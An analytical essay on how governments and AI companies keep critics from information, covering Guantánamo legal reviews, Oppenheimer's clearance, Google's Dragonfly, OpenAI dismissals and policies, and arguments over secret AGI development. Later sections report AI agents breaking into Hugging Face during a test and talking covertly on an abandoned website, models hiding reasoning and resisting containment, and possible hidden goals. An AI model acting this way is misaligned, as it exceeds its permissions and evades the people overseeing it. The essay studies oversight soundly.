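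In his defence, Haynes told the committee that the department's leaders felt the decision was taking too long and that Rumsfeld had asked for a recommendation. The officers who made the original request believed that a prisoner, Mohammed al-Qahtani, was withholding what he knew about al-Qaeda a year after the September 11 attacks, so Haynes might sincerely have preferred a quick answer to a long review. But urgency does not explain why he ignored the objections, since the services had already written them and he could have summarized them in a paragraph.

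There was also a security argument for limiting who saw the request, since prisoners who learned which methods to expect could prepare for them. But Dalton's reviewers would have been military lawyers and officials whom the government already trusted with secrets. The stated worry also covered the services' analysis of why the methods might be illegal. That analysis was decision information, which would have helped a critic, a journalist or a prosecutor far more than a prisoner.

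This case is stronger evidence of deliberate exclusion than the surveillance programme is. Someone stopped a review that was under way, after the objections had arrived, and reportedly gave the spread of those objections as a reason. The evidence for that reason is weak because it rests on Dalton's memory, about six years later, of what Myers told her Haynes wanted. Haynes may have feared a leak to the press more than he feared the lawyers' arguments, but that would still be a wish to avoid embarrassment, not a security need.

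Dalton kept her post and her access, and she and Myers later concluded that the approved methods could be lawful, so she is a weak example of a silenced opponent. The committee called the review behind that conclusion "grossly deficient" and noted that the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had reached the opposite view. The exclusion removed the other lawyers from the discussion, so Dalton had to judge the request without them.

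The objections eventually prevailed, but only temporarily. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, learned from Navy investigators in December 2002 how interrogators were treating prisoners at Guantánamo. He complained to Haynes, without result. On January 15, 2003, he sent Haynes a draft memo that described the methods as cruel and possibly torture, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless the department suspended their use. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval the same day. A signed memo would have put Mora's warning on the record, and officials could not later have denied receiving it.

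Rumsfeld then set up a working group that included the services' lawyers. The Justice Department supplied its legal framework in an opinion written by Yoo, and several of the military's senior lawyers objected in writing. The group completed its final report in April 2003. Mora later said he had not known it was finished and had assumed the Defense Department had dropped it. If so, critics took part in the formal process without learning its result.

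### Oppenheimer's clearance

Both of those disputes were about access to particular documents. Oppenheimer, by contrast, lost his security clearance, the government's general permission to see secret material. Without a clearance, no work assignment can give a person a need to know.

Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them thought a weapon of unlimited power might become a tool of genocide. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the programme to go ahead. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who had argued for the bomb, became the commission's chairman in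 1953. By then Oppenheimer was only a consultant, with a contract that ran until June 30, 1954.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets while they investigated. The commission issued its charges in a letter in December. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

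Security officers had good reason to worry about Oppenheimer, because he had misled investigators about an attempt at espionage. In early 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months to tell security officers about the approach. When he did, he invented parts of the story and at first withheld Chevalier's name. He admitted at his hearing in 1954 that he had lied.

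The commission had known about this since 1947, when it reviewed the file and left Oppenheimer's clearance in place. Strauss, then a commissioner, raised no objection. By 1953, Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Eisenhower had tightened the rules so that the government had to be satisfied that employing someone was "clearly consistent" with national security. The stricter rule gives the commission a respectable defence, since the same facts could pass the old test and fail the new one. Officials also feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack them if they did nothing.

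The hearing itself makes this justification hard to accept. Before it began, the three members of the hearing board spent a week reading the FBI's file with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Secrecy rules kept Oppenheimer's lawyers from reading that file, though it contained evidence against him. Lloyd Garrison, who led the defence, at first chose not to apply for a clearance. When he changed his mind, the commission did not grant him one in time, and he had to leave the room during secret testimony. The FBI also listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed what it learned, including the defence's plans, to Strauss, who was among those trying to remove him.

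The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but it voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commissioners upheld the result four to one on June 29, a day before his contract ran out. The majority relied on his associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character. They denied that his advice on the hydrogen bomb had counted against him, although it had been among the charges and the board had given it weight. Henry Smyth, who dissented, saw no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

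The commission could have protected itself more easily by letting Oppenheimer's contract lapse. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." The commission may have held a hearing instead because other agencies were still seeking Oppenheimer's advice, which his clearance made easy. But that would mean the aim was to end his influence on policy, as his supporters suspected.

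In December 2022 the US Energy Department, the commission's successor, annulled the decision. In her *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said the commission had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the case had nothing to do with mishandling atomic secrets, and the order treated it as largely an effort to discredit Oppenheimer. The laboratory is not a neutral source, because Oppenheimer founded and once directed it. The department annulled the decision because the process was unfair, which does not establish that a fair board would have cleared him.

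The 1954 transcript and the FBI's files are better evidence, and they support the view that the motives were mixed and the wish to exclude a critic was the stronger one. Motives also differed from person to person. Borden seems to have believed his accusation, and Eisenhower could hardly have ignored it. Strauss had known the most damaging information in the file for years but acted on it only after Oppenheimer became his opponent. A security concern can therefore be real and still be a pretext for the person who chooses when to raise it.

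### How investigators could prove what happened

The evidence in these cases exists largely because officials wrote things down before they knew who would read them. Goldsmith and Mueller took notes during the 2004 dispute. The FBI agents guarding Ashcroft recorded that Gonzales and Card entered his room at 7:35 p.m. and left at 7:40 p.m. The NSA kept count of how many people it had cleared and when, so anyone can now compare the 500 people on the list with the three lawyers who were missing from it. The services had put their objections to the request from Guantánamo in writing because the Joint Chiefs' staff had asked for them, so the record shows that Haynes did not mention them.

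Investigators also needed the power to obtain these documents. The 2008 law that ordered the surveillance review required the inspectors general to examine who had access to the legal opinions, and they interviewed about 200 people. The Senate committee could issue subpoenas, and its staff interviewed more than 70 people for the interrogation inquiry, according to the *Levin-McCain Statement on Senate Armed Services Committee Report* (2008). But the inspectors general could not make former officials talk, and two of the committee's key witnesses could not remember the most important conversation.

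Publication took longer. The Defense Department spent five months reviewing the Senate report before the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, could release a declassified version. He introduced that version in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2009). The public got the classified surveillance report in 2015, with many passages blacked out, because The New York Times had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. The last secret parts of Oppenheimer's hearing came out in 2014, sixty years after it ended.

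Most of these tools do not exist at an AI company. No inspector general can inspect its files, and the Freedom of Information Act applies only to government agencies. A board can hire a law firm to investigate, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but the board decides how much of the findings to publish. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its leaders to testify, but only if someone has a legal claim and the access list is relevant to it. The company may also withhold its lawyers' advice, which courts protect for businesses much as the White House protected Yoo's opinion.

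Government investigators could also compare what officials did with what rules or customs required. The Office of Legal Counsel had a tradition of peer review, the Joint Chiefs' lawyer normally finished her reviews, and the Atomic Energy Commission had regulations for its hearings. If an AI company has never written down which reviewers must see a project, investigators have no such standard to use. Critics inside a company are also less independent. The Air Force's lawyers did not work for Haynes, and Comey had been confirmed by the Senate. Safety researchers usually answer to the same chief executive as the executives they question.

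Company insiders face less legal risk than government insiders when they disclose secrets. The FBI searched Tamm's house after his disclosure, and he spent years under criminal investigation, because the secret belonged to the government. An employee who reveals that an AI model failed a safety test risks her job and perhaps a lawsuit, but is much less likely to go to prison. The public may therefore hear about a dispute at a company within weeks, from people who remember it well, but never see the documents that would show who was right.

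## Safety and privacy staff left out of projects at AI companies

Four people who worked on Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google planned for China, told The Intercept that executives kept out of key meetings the privacy and security staff whose job was to review the project (*Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, 2018). Yonatan Zunger, who had been an engineer at Google for 14 years, gave his name, while the other three still worked there and stayed anonymous. Most of what is publicly known about Dragonfly comes from employees who talked to a reporter.

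A few Google executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing the search engine in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype early the next year. The search engine would block thousands of words and phrases, such as "student protest", and link each person's searches to their phone number. In February 2017, executives told a small group of staff that it would depend on a Chinese partner with data centres, probably in Beijing or Shanghai. The Chinese government could easily access the records there. Zunger warned that people might be interrogated or detained for their searches.

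Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product before launch, and it had assigned Zunger the privacy review in January. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, opposed Zunger's work from the start. At one meeting, Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to check whether hackers could break into the system and whether users would control their own data. Zunger recalled him answering, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The three anonymous sources corroborated Zunger's account. Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment.

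The reviewers, six to eight people, wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that the authorities would expect Google to work as part of their surveillance system, and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to refuse their requests or tell users about them. Zunger meant to present these findings to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was postponed several times. When it took place in late June 2017, nobody had told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. Zunger, who had already decided to take a job elsewhere, believed this was deliberate. He does not know what became of the report.

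### Why Dragonfly was secret

Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly. Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project. Leaders often avoided written notes. Teams within the project had to communicate through Beaumont's staff, even about technical questions. Zunger called this "highly unusual" and said that even Google's most confidential projects normally allowed open discussion among the people working on them.

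Staff also could not raise the project directly with Pichai, the company's founders or its chief lawyer. Beaumont told them that co-founder Sergey Brin wanted the company to return to China, but Brin later told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Two sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure the team, and the ban on asking Brin would have made that hard to discover.

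Google had an ordinary business reason for secrecy. It needed approval from Chinese officials, and publicity could upset the negotiations. That was a reason to keep most employees out, but not to hold the June meeting without the reviewers. They already knew the plan, so inviting them would have added almost no risk of a leak. A need-to-know rule would have let them in because the review was their assigned work.

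One current employee said that leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations", and Zunger also thought the restrictions were meant to prevent objections. These are subordinates' judgements of what executives wanted, and no document has emerged in which an executive admits it. After months of hostility to the review, the failure to invite the reviewers was more likely deliberate than a clerical mistake. Nobody is reported to have told them that security required their exclusion, so this part of the case does not show security being used as a pretext. The confidentiality rules fit the critics' charge more closely, since they stopped the project's staff from alerting colleagues who might object.

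Google (2018) replied that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, as it always did. It said any launch would require a full privacy review, and that this exploratory project had never got that far. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) reports that Caesar Sengupta, a vice president who helped lead Dragonfly, also denied that executives had sidelined the reviewers.

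Google's statement does not rule out the complaint, because executives can consult reviewers and then keep the reviewers' findings from the people who decide. "Exploratory" is also a doubtful description, since managers had told staff to have the search engine ready to launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* reported that about 300 people were involved, most of them full-time. A final review would have come after roughly two years of their work, when major changes would have been expensive.

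### How the privacy team found out

The reviewers eventually affected the project, after the press revealed how it used people's search queries. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent queries to Baidu, Google's main competitor in China. Dragonfly engineers collected large sets of these queries, used them to find out which results Chinese censors would block, and built a blacklist of thousands of websites. Google's rules called for privacy staff to review such use of people's searches, but the privacy team learned of it only when The Intercept reported it in August 2018.

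The team confronted the executives in charge, and Google then barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as Malaysia and the United States instead, but those searches were too different to make the results accurate. Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects. Two sources said the dispute had in effect ended Dragonfly, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*.

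This exclusion could have been unintended, because an engineer who wanted realistic data may not have thought to ask the privacy team. Either way, it had a large effect, because the reviewers could otherwise have raised the same objection before the engineers built so much on the data. The reviewers succeeded partly through their own authority and partly because human rights groups, senators and many Google employees were by then protesting against the project.

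Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that Google had "terminated" Dragonfly, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated* reports that Google told reporters this was nothing new and that it had no plans to launch a search engine in China. When asked whether this ruled out a future launch, a spokesperson repeated the statement.

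### Few reports from 2025 and 2026

Less detail is known about safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. There is no known case, from a named person or several independent sources, in which either company cited security to refuse a safety employee access to a model, method or plan. It is unclear whether this has happened at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and the record at OpenAI and Anthropic can't settle that.

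The reported refusals of access concern people outside the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine their new ones. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Apollo Research is using a four-month pilot at OpenAI to study whether the company's models might act against their users and whether its safeguards would catch it. OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, researchers at Nightingale said in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

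A company can have reasons to restrict outsiders that do not apply to its own staff, whom it has screened and can supervise. Outsiders are also freer to complain, since an evaluator has to explain publicly why its findings are incomplete, while an employee who describes a restricted project to a reporter may lose her job. Companies could therefore be denying their own staff access more often than the public record suggests.

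The lack of reports counts more strongly against the critics' charge if the company would have refused many people. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a company has refused access to ten safety employees or to none, and that each person refused independently has a 10% chance of telling a reporter. The probability that all ten would stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If no report appears, the observer should lower the probability of the refusals from 50% to 26%. If the two possibilities were one refusal or none, the lack of a report would lower the probability only to 47%.

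The lack of reports is therefore moderate evidence against widespread refusals, but almost no evidence against an occasional one and none about projects that safety staff have never heard of. The 10% is a guess, but employees have been willing to talk about other things. For example, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit in 2026 and published an essay about OpenAI. His main complaint, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), was that the company moves too fast from one launch to the next to be careful.

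### How much ordinary insiders know

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has published an estimate of what people learn by working at an AI company. Its author, who frequently discusses AI with employees of these companies, guessed that what he would learn in a job at a leading company would help his safety work about as much as knowing now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar.

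Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get* that the companies have "some compartmentalization", but that becoming a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. They think employees' most important advantage is knowing how a company trains its models to behave well, what goes wrong and how the company responds. This is the knowledge a safety critic most needs. If it is widely shared among technical staff, the companies are not generally hiding safety problems from those staff.

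Buck and Anders acknowledge that their estimate is uncertain. It also describes a typical technical employee, and a critic who is unwelcome on a project that worries her could know much less about it than her colleagues, even if she is well informed on average. By their count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. While the company used information tenting to protect the project, employees without clearance may have known little more about it than outsiders did.

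Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The company promises to give the complete report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone with regular clearance, partly so that employees can object if the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk.

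If Anthropic keeps this promise, that is good evidence that it has no general policy of keeping staff ignorant. But Anthropic's policy does not specify which 200 employees receive the full report, so the company could leave out a particular critic and still meet the number. The promise also takes effect late, because it covers final reports, which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have already approved. Anthropic also commits to seek internal feedback on drafts, which could give critics an earlier opportunity to comment, but it does not specify whom it will ask.

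OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no similar promise, although the company's separate Preparedness Framework covers some of the same topics. The *Frontier Governance Framework* limits access to unreleased model parameters to authorized staff and provides for regular reviews of who has access. Reviewers could notice that safety staff have been left out, but the reviews might only be used to remove people's access.

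The best recent evidence that information about decisions spreads inside the companies comes from an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that more than two dozen sources knew about the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models. They knew that these models were much more powerful than the public ones, that the companies had found them hard to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning. They also knew that colleagues disagreed about whether to release the models, keep them for internal use, or stop training new ones.

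Need-to-know rules had evidently not kept these people from learning that something was wrong. Some employees thought executives were out of touch with the dangers and feared the executives would choose profit over safety. Their complaint was that leaders did not listen, not that they lacked access to information. But reporters hear from people who know something, so the article does not show how many safety staff knew nothing. Some of the sources also worked outside the two companies. And a researcher may know that her colleagues are arguing about a model without having seen the test results she would need to join in.

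If the companies kept their best models for internal use, employees' access would matter more. Outside researchers can find dangers in a released model that its developer missed, but they can't examine one that never leaves the company. Employees would then be almost the only people able to object.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned about staff being left out of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he expects that AGI's existence would by default stay secret for some months, known only to a few closed-off teams, the leadership, and security staff.

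He thinks leaders would want to prolong the secrecy because they would fear a public backlash, competitors trying harder to catch up, and opponents who might shut the project down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. An AGI project would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly, because the AI would do much of the research.

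Fewer people make a secret easier to keep. Suppose a project with 300 staff has a 50% chance of leaking within 18 months, roughly the time Dragonfly stayed secret. If 30 people could do the same work, and each was as likely to leak as before, the chance would be:

1 − 0.5^(30/300) ≈ 6.7%

Employees could stop relying on a leak to bring in outside critics, as happened at Google. Those 30 people would also have to catch any errors themselves. Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would check whether the AI could be trusted, and that a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

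He worries that an AI could acquire goals its developers did not intend and hide this from them. Because the developers could not notice and fix this error as they can most others, a single one might be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its overseers. He thinks a small group developing AI in secret would most likely believe the AI was safe when it was not. Even if it was safe, the group would have enormous power over everyone else.

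Adding reviewers can greatly improve the chance of catching a flaw. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that 30 reviewers would all miss it is 0.98^30, or about 55%. With 300 reviewers, it falls to about 0.2%. In practice it would fall by less, because reviewers who rely on the same tests tend to miss the same things. People from outside the project help most when they can run their own tests, which NASA's safety staff could not do.

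Kokotajlo proposes that companies tell the public what their best internal models can do and publish their arguments for why those models are safe, while keeping the model weights secret. Employees could criticize these arguments publicly without getting approval first, and at least ten thousand outside researchers could test the models under close monitoring. He used to believe that openness would intensify a dangerous race between developers, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He admits that his proposals would help some bad actors learn things sooner, and that he is not confident in the details.

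### The reply from the risk of theft

People who fear theft can reply that secrecy would be most valuable for the systems Kokotajlo describes. Someone who stole the weights of a model that can replace a company's researchers would, in effect, have stolen the research staff. The thief could retrain the model to remove its restrictions and run it without monitoring, so the developer's safety work would no longer protect anyone. For models this capable, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even groups backed by the most powerful governments could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

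Giving ten thousand researchers access would also create ten thousand accounts to attack. If each had a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in a given year, at least one almost certainly would be. A hijacked account would not give an attacker the weights, but the attacker could use the model until someone noticed, or train another model on its answers. The attacker might also learn from a published safety argument which safeguards were weakest.

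In OpenAI's early years, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI got closer, because he worried that someone else would build an unsafe AI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the message. OpenAI's leaders therefore had a safety argument for secrecy long before the current disputes, when they had little to hide from safety staff. This makes it harder to dismiss the argument as a pretext invented to use against critics, though an executive could still misuse it later.

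Kokotajlo answers that leaders exaggerate the harm of openness, since their main foreign rivals will learn the important facts by spying anyway. Stalin, for example, knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The comparison is less convincing for competitors in the same country and for developers who give their models away, since they have far fewer spies than the Soviet Union had, so secrecy can work against them. Buck and Anders have heard, for example, that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the training method behind its reasoning models.

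The two sides disagree least about protecting model weights, which Kokotajlo also supports. They disagree more about whether announcing what a model can do would speed up competitors, which no one has measured well. The risk of theft is a much stronger reason to deny access to thousands of outsiders than to keep a few of the company's own safety researchers off a closed project, since those researchers do not need a copy of the weights.

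Compartmentalization can also limit what leaders do in secret. Anthropic recommends internal barriers and monitoring strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on using models that could automate AI research. It plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that departs from its published principles. Such a system might catch an executive who gives a model hidden goals, one of Kokotajlo's fears. It might also flag a safety researcher collecting documents for a complaint, so critics would have reason to care who can search the logs and who investigates the AI's findings.

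## Safety researchers dismissed for how they handled information

A company that leaves a critic off an access list keeps her out of one project, but if it dismisses her for mishandling information, she loses her influence on all of them. Many employees sometimes break a rule about information. They open a document that turned up in a search, send a file to the wrong person, or answer a colleague in a messaging app the company hasn't approved. No company can dismiss everyone who does this, so whoever enforces the rules has to choose whom to punish. Enforcement is selective when one person is punished for a breach that others commit without consequence, and the reason is unrelated to the breach.

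Suppose an employee has a 5% chance of committing a minor breach in any given month. The chance that she commits at least one in three years is:

1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 84%

An executive who wants to remove a particular researcher can usually find a rule violation that justifies it by having someone search the researcher's records. The violation would be real, and an investigator with no grudge would find it too, so proving it doesn't show why the company examined her conduct.

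A company can also begin punishing conduct it used to tolerate, or fire one person for something that got another a warning. Fair employers do such things too, as when they investigate the people whose access matches a leak, tighten their rules after a theft, or treat repeat offenders more harshly. To tell retaliation from fair enforcement, an observer needs to know how the company treated people who did the same thing but had not criticized it.

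### Google's protesters and its data rules

In November 2019 Google fired four employees for what it called "clear and repeated violations" of its data-security policies. Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman had all taken part in protests at the company, including one against selling its services to US Customs and Border Protection. Three days before the firings, Berland and Rivers had spoken at a rally outside Google's San Francisco office.

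Google told its staff that the four had systematically searched for colleagues' work and passed on business information that their jobs did not require. According to Google, they continued after managers reminded them of the policy, and some of the information ended up outside the company. One of them had set up notifications about the calendars of many employees in other teams. Google said some of those employees felt unsafe when they found out.

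The workers' supporters replied that reading widely in internal documents was part of Google's culture, and that the company advertised this openness to recruits. Earlier in 2019, Google had tightened its rules on opening such documents. The supporters argued that the new rules were so vague that employees opened documents at their own risk and executives decided afterwards whom to punish.

Google fired a fifth employee, the security engineer Kathryn Spiers, in December. She had written a browser notification that told colleagues of their right to organize when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired that was known for advising employers against unions. Google said she had misused her privileged access to change a security tool, and that it would have fired her whatever the message said. Spiers answered that engineers often made such changes, sometimes just to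 share a hobby. During a walkout in 2018, someone had changed the default desktop wallpaper to show the Linux penguin holding a protest sign, and she said Google had not reacted this way.

In December 2020, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organize, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and questioning employees and of firing Berland and Spiers for legally protected activity. They also called Google's rule against looking at certain colleagues' calendars unlawful. The agency at first rejected the other three workers' claims but took them up in 2021, after its leadership had changed. Google settled privately with the workers before a judge ruled on the complaint, so no court decided why the company had fired them.

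The proceedings did produce evidence of motive. A judge ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, an anti-union campaign that ran from late 2018 to early 2020. One of the company's lawyers had said its purpose was to convince employees "that unions suck". Google replied that the case was about employees who had breached security protocols, not about unions.

These documents show that Google wanted to discourage organizing in the months when it fired the five, but not that the people who decided on the dismissals acted for that reason. Spiers's wallpaper example comes closest to a comparison with someone who wasn't punished, though a wallpaper is less sensitive than a security tool. The record doesn't show how many employees opened similar documents or followed colleagues' calendars and kept their jobs. About 20,000 people had joined the 2018 walkout, so Google was not firing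 everyone who protested. It may have singled out a few organizers, or the five may have gone further than the others in searching for information.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and the document he shared

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. The Information broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner had been on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

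Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses at length in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He first shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. Some weeks later, after a serious security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the leaders were unhappy that the board then pressed them about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for sending the memo.

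The alleged leak involved a different document. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that colleagues commonly asked outsiders for such feedback. When he asked OpenAI what had been confidential, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly a secret, since the company had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year deadline in 2023.

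Before OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and government, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done when the board removed Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He also said he was told that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again.

OpenAI contradicted that last point. A spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. She said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Her account matches the intrusion into OpenAI's messaging systems in early 2023, but Aschenbrenner described an incident during his own time there. Either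 he got the sequence wrong or the two sides meant different events.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for an alleged leak and for a memo to directors about weak security. The leak charge looks selective because colleagues who sent out drafts for comment apparently kept their jobs, though his draft may have revealed more than theirs did. Confidentiality was a poor reason to object to the memo, however colleagues were treated, because the directors who received it were entitled to know about weak security and were unlikely to pass the information to spies. An executive could still have had a managerial reason to object, such as wanting employees to raise complaints with their superiors before going to the board.

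Almost all of this evidence comes from Aschenbrenner. Neither the notes of his dismissal meeting nor the document he shared is public, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone at the meeting mentioned the memo or how sensitive the document was. OpenAI also fired Izmailov, who is not known to have sent the board a memo, so the memo does not explain his dismissal. A real leak investigation could have implicated both men, or OpenAI may have had a different reason in each case.

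### What OpenAI's policy forbids and protects

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, lists the kinds of misconduct that employees should report. The examples under security include improper system access, bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data, taking internal information out of the company, and using alternative communication channels without authorization. Examples under other headings include unauthorized disclosure to third parties and moving documents outside OpenAI's systems, "unless protected by law".

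Several of these categories are broad enough to cover both theft and ordinary office habits. An employee who arranges lunch with a colleague over a private messaging app has arguably used an alternative channel. OpenAI's security policies, not this list, define each offence, and they may be much more precise. But the list does not separate minor breaches from serious ones or give the penalty for each, so an employee could not learn from this document alone which breach could get her fired.

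The policy protects anyone who reports misconduct or an AI safety concern in good faith. A safety concern is any concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, including failures to follow the company's safety framework and gaps in how it launches products. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, but not if they know that what they say is false.

Under OpenAI's policy, retaliation for raising a concern includes dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you." An executive who kept a researcher off access lists because of her objections would therefore violate the policy. The researcher would still have to prove that this was the reason, and the policy does not give her a right to see the access records that might help.

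An OpenAI employee can raise a safety concern with colleagues during normal work or report it to the compliance department, anonymously if she chooses. Compliance and the relevant experts then decide whether to pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The stated goal is to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. A reviewer could use this process if she thinks a project's owner has withheld test results from the people approving a launch. But the policy does not list individual directors among the people she can approach, so it leaves unclear how OpenAI would now treat a memo like Aschenbrenner's.

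Employees may also report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy defines these as government bodies, such as regulators, the police, Congress and the hotline of California's attorney general. The definition does not include journalists or private safety organizations, even ones that OpenAI has hired. European Union law protects public disclosure in a few situations, such as when danger is imminent. A San Francisco researcher worried about a model would be protected if she told a senator's office, but this part of the policy would not cover her if she told an outside AI safety expert who could judge whether she was right.

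Under the policy, compliance, employee relations or one of the security teams may lead the investigation, depending on the report, and the investigator then agrees on any punishment with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, which should keep accused managers from investigating themselves. But OpenAI employees still investigate and judge their colleagues, even when the dispute is about how the company treats its critics.

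### The limits on METR's audit

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to investigate. Redwood Research also received information. METR published its report in late August.

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9 that OpenAI might have limited the audit. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms, given the auditors data on only one week of the agents' activity, and restricted their access in other ways (Blumenthal, 2026). Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site for weeks to communicate with one another.

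Auditors can miss evidence if they see only a short window of activity. If agents misbehave over eight weeks but do something revealing only once, auditors who see one randomly chosen week will miss it seven times out of eight. They may also mistake a long-standing problem for a brief one. Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had received the complete logs, whether OpenAI had refused any of their requests, and why. He set a deadline of September 24.

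OpenAI could have had good reasons to limit the audit to one week of the agents' logs. The logs may describe unfixed security holes and unpublished features of the models, and a one-week audit finishes sooner than one covering several months. Protecting those secrets would justify removing certain passages or having the auditors read the logs on OpenAI's own computers. It is a less convincing reason to withhold whole weeks, since the withheld logs presumably contain the same kinds of secrets as the ones OpenAI handed over. OpenAI may also have chosen that week because the break-in happened then. METR published a detailed and unflattering report, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to suppress the whole story.

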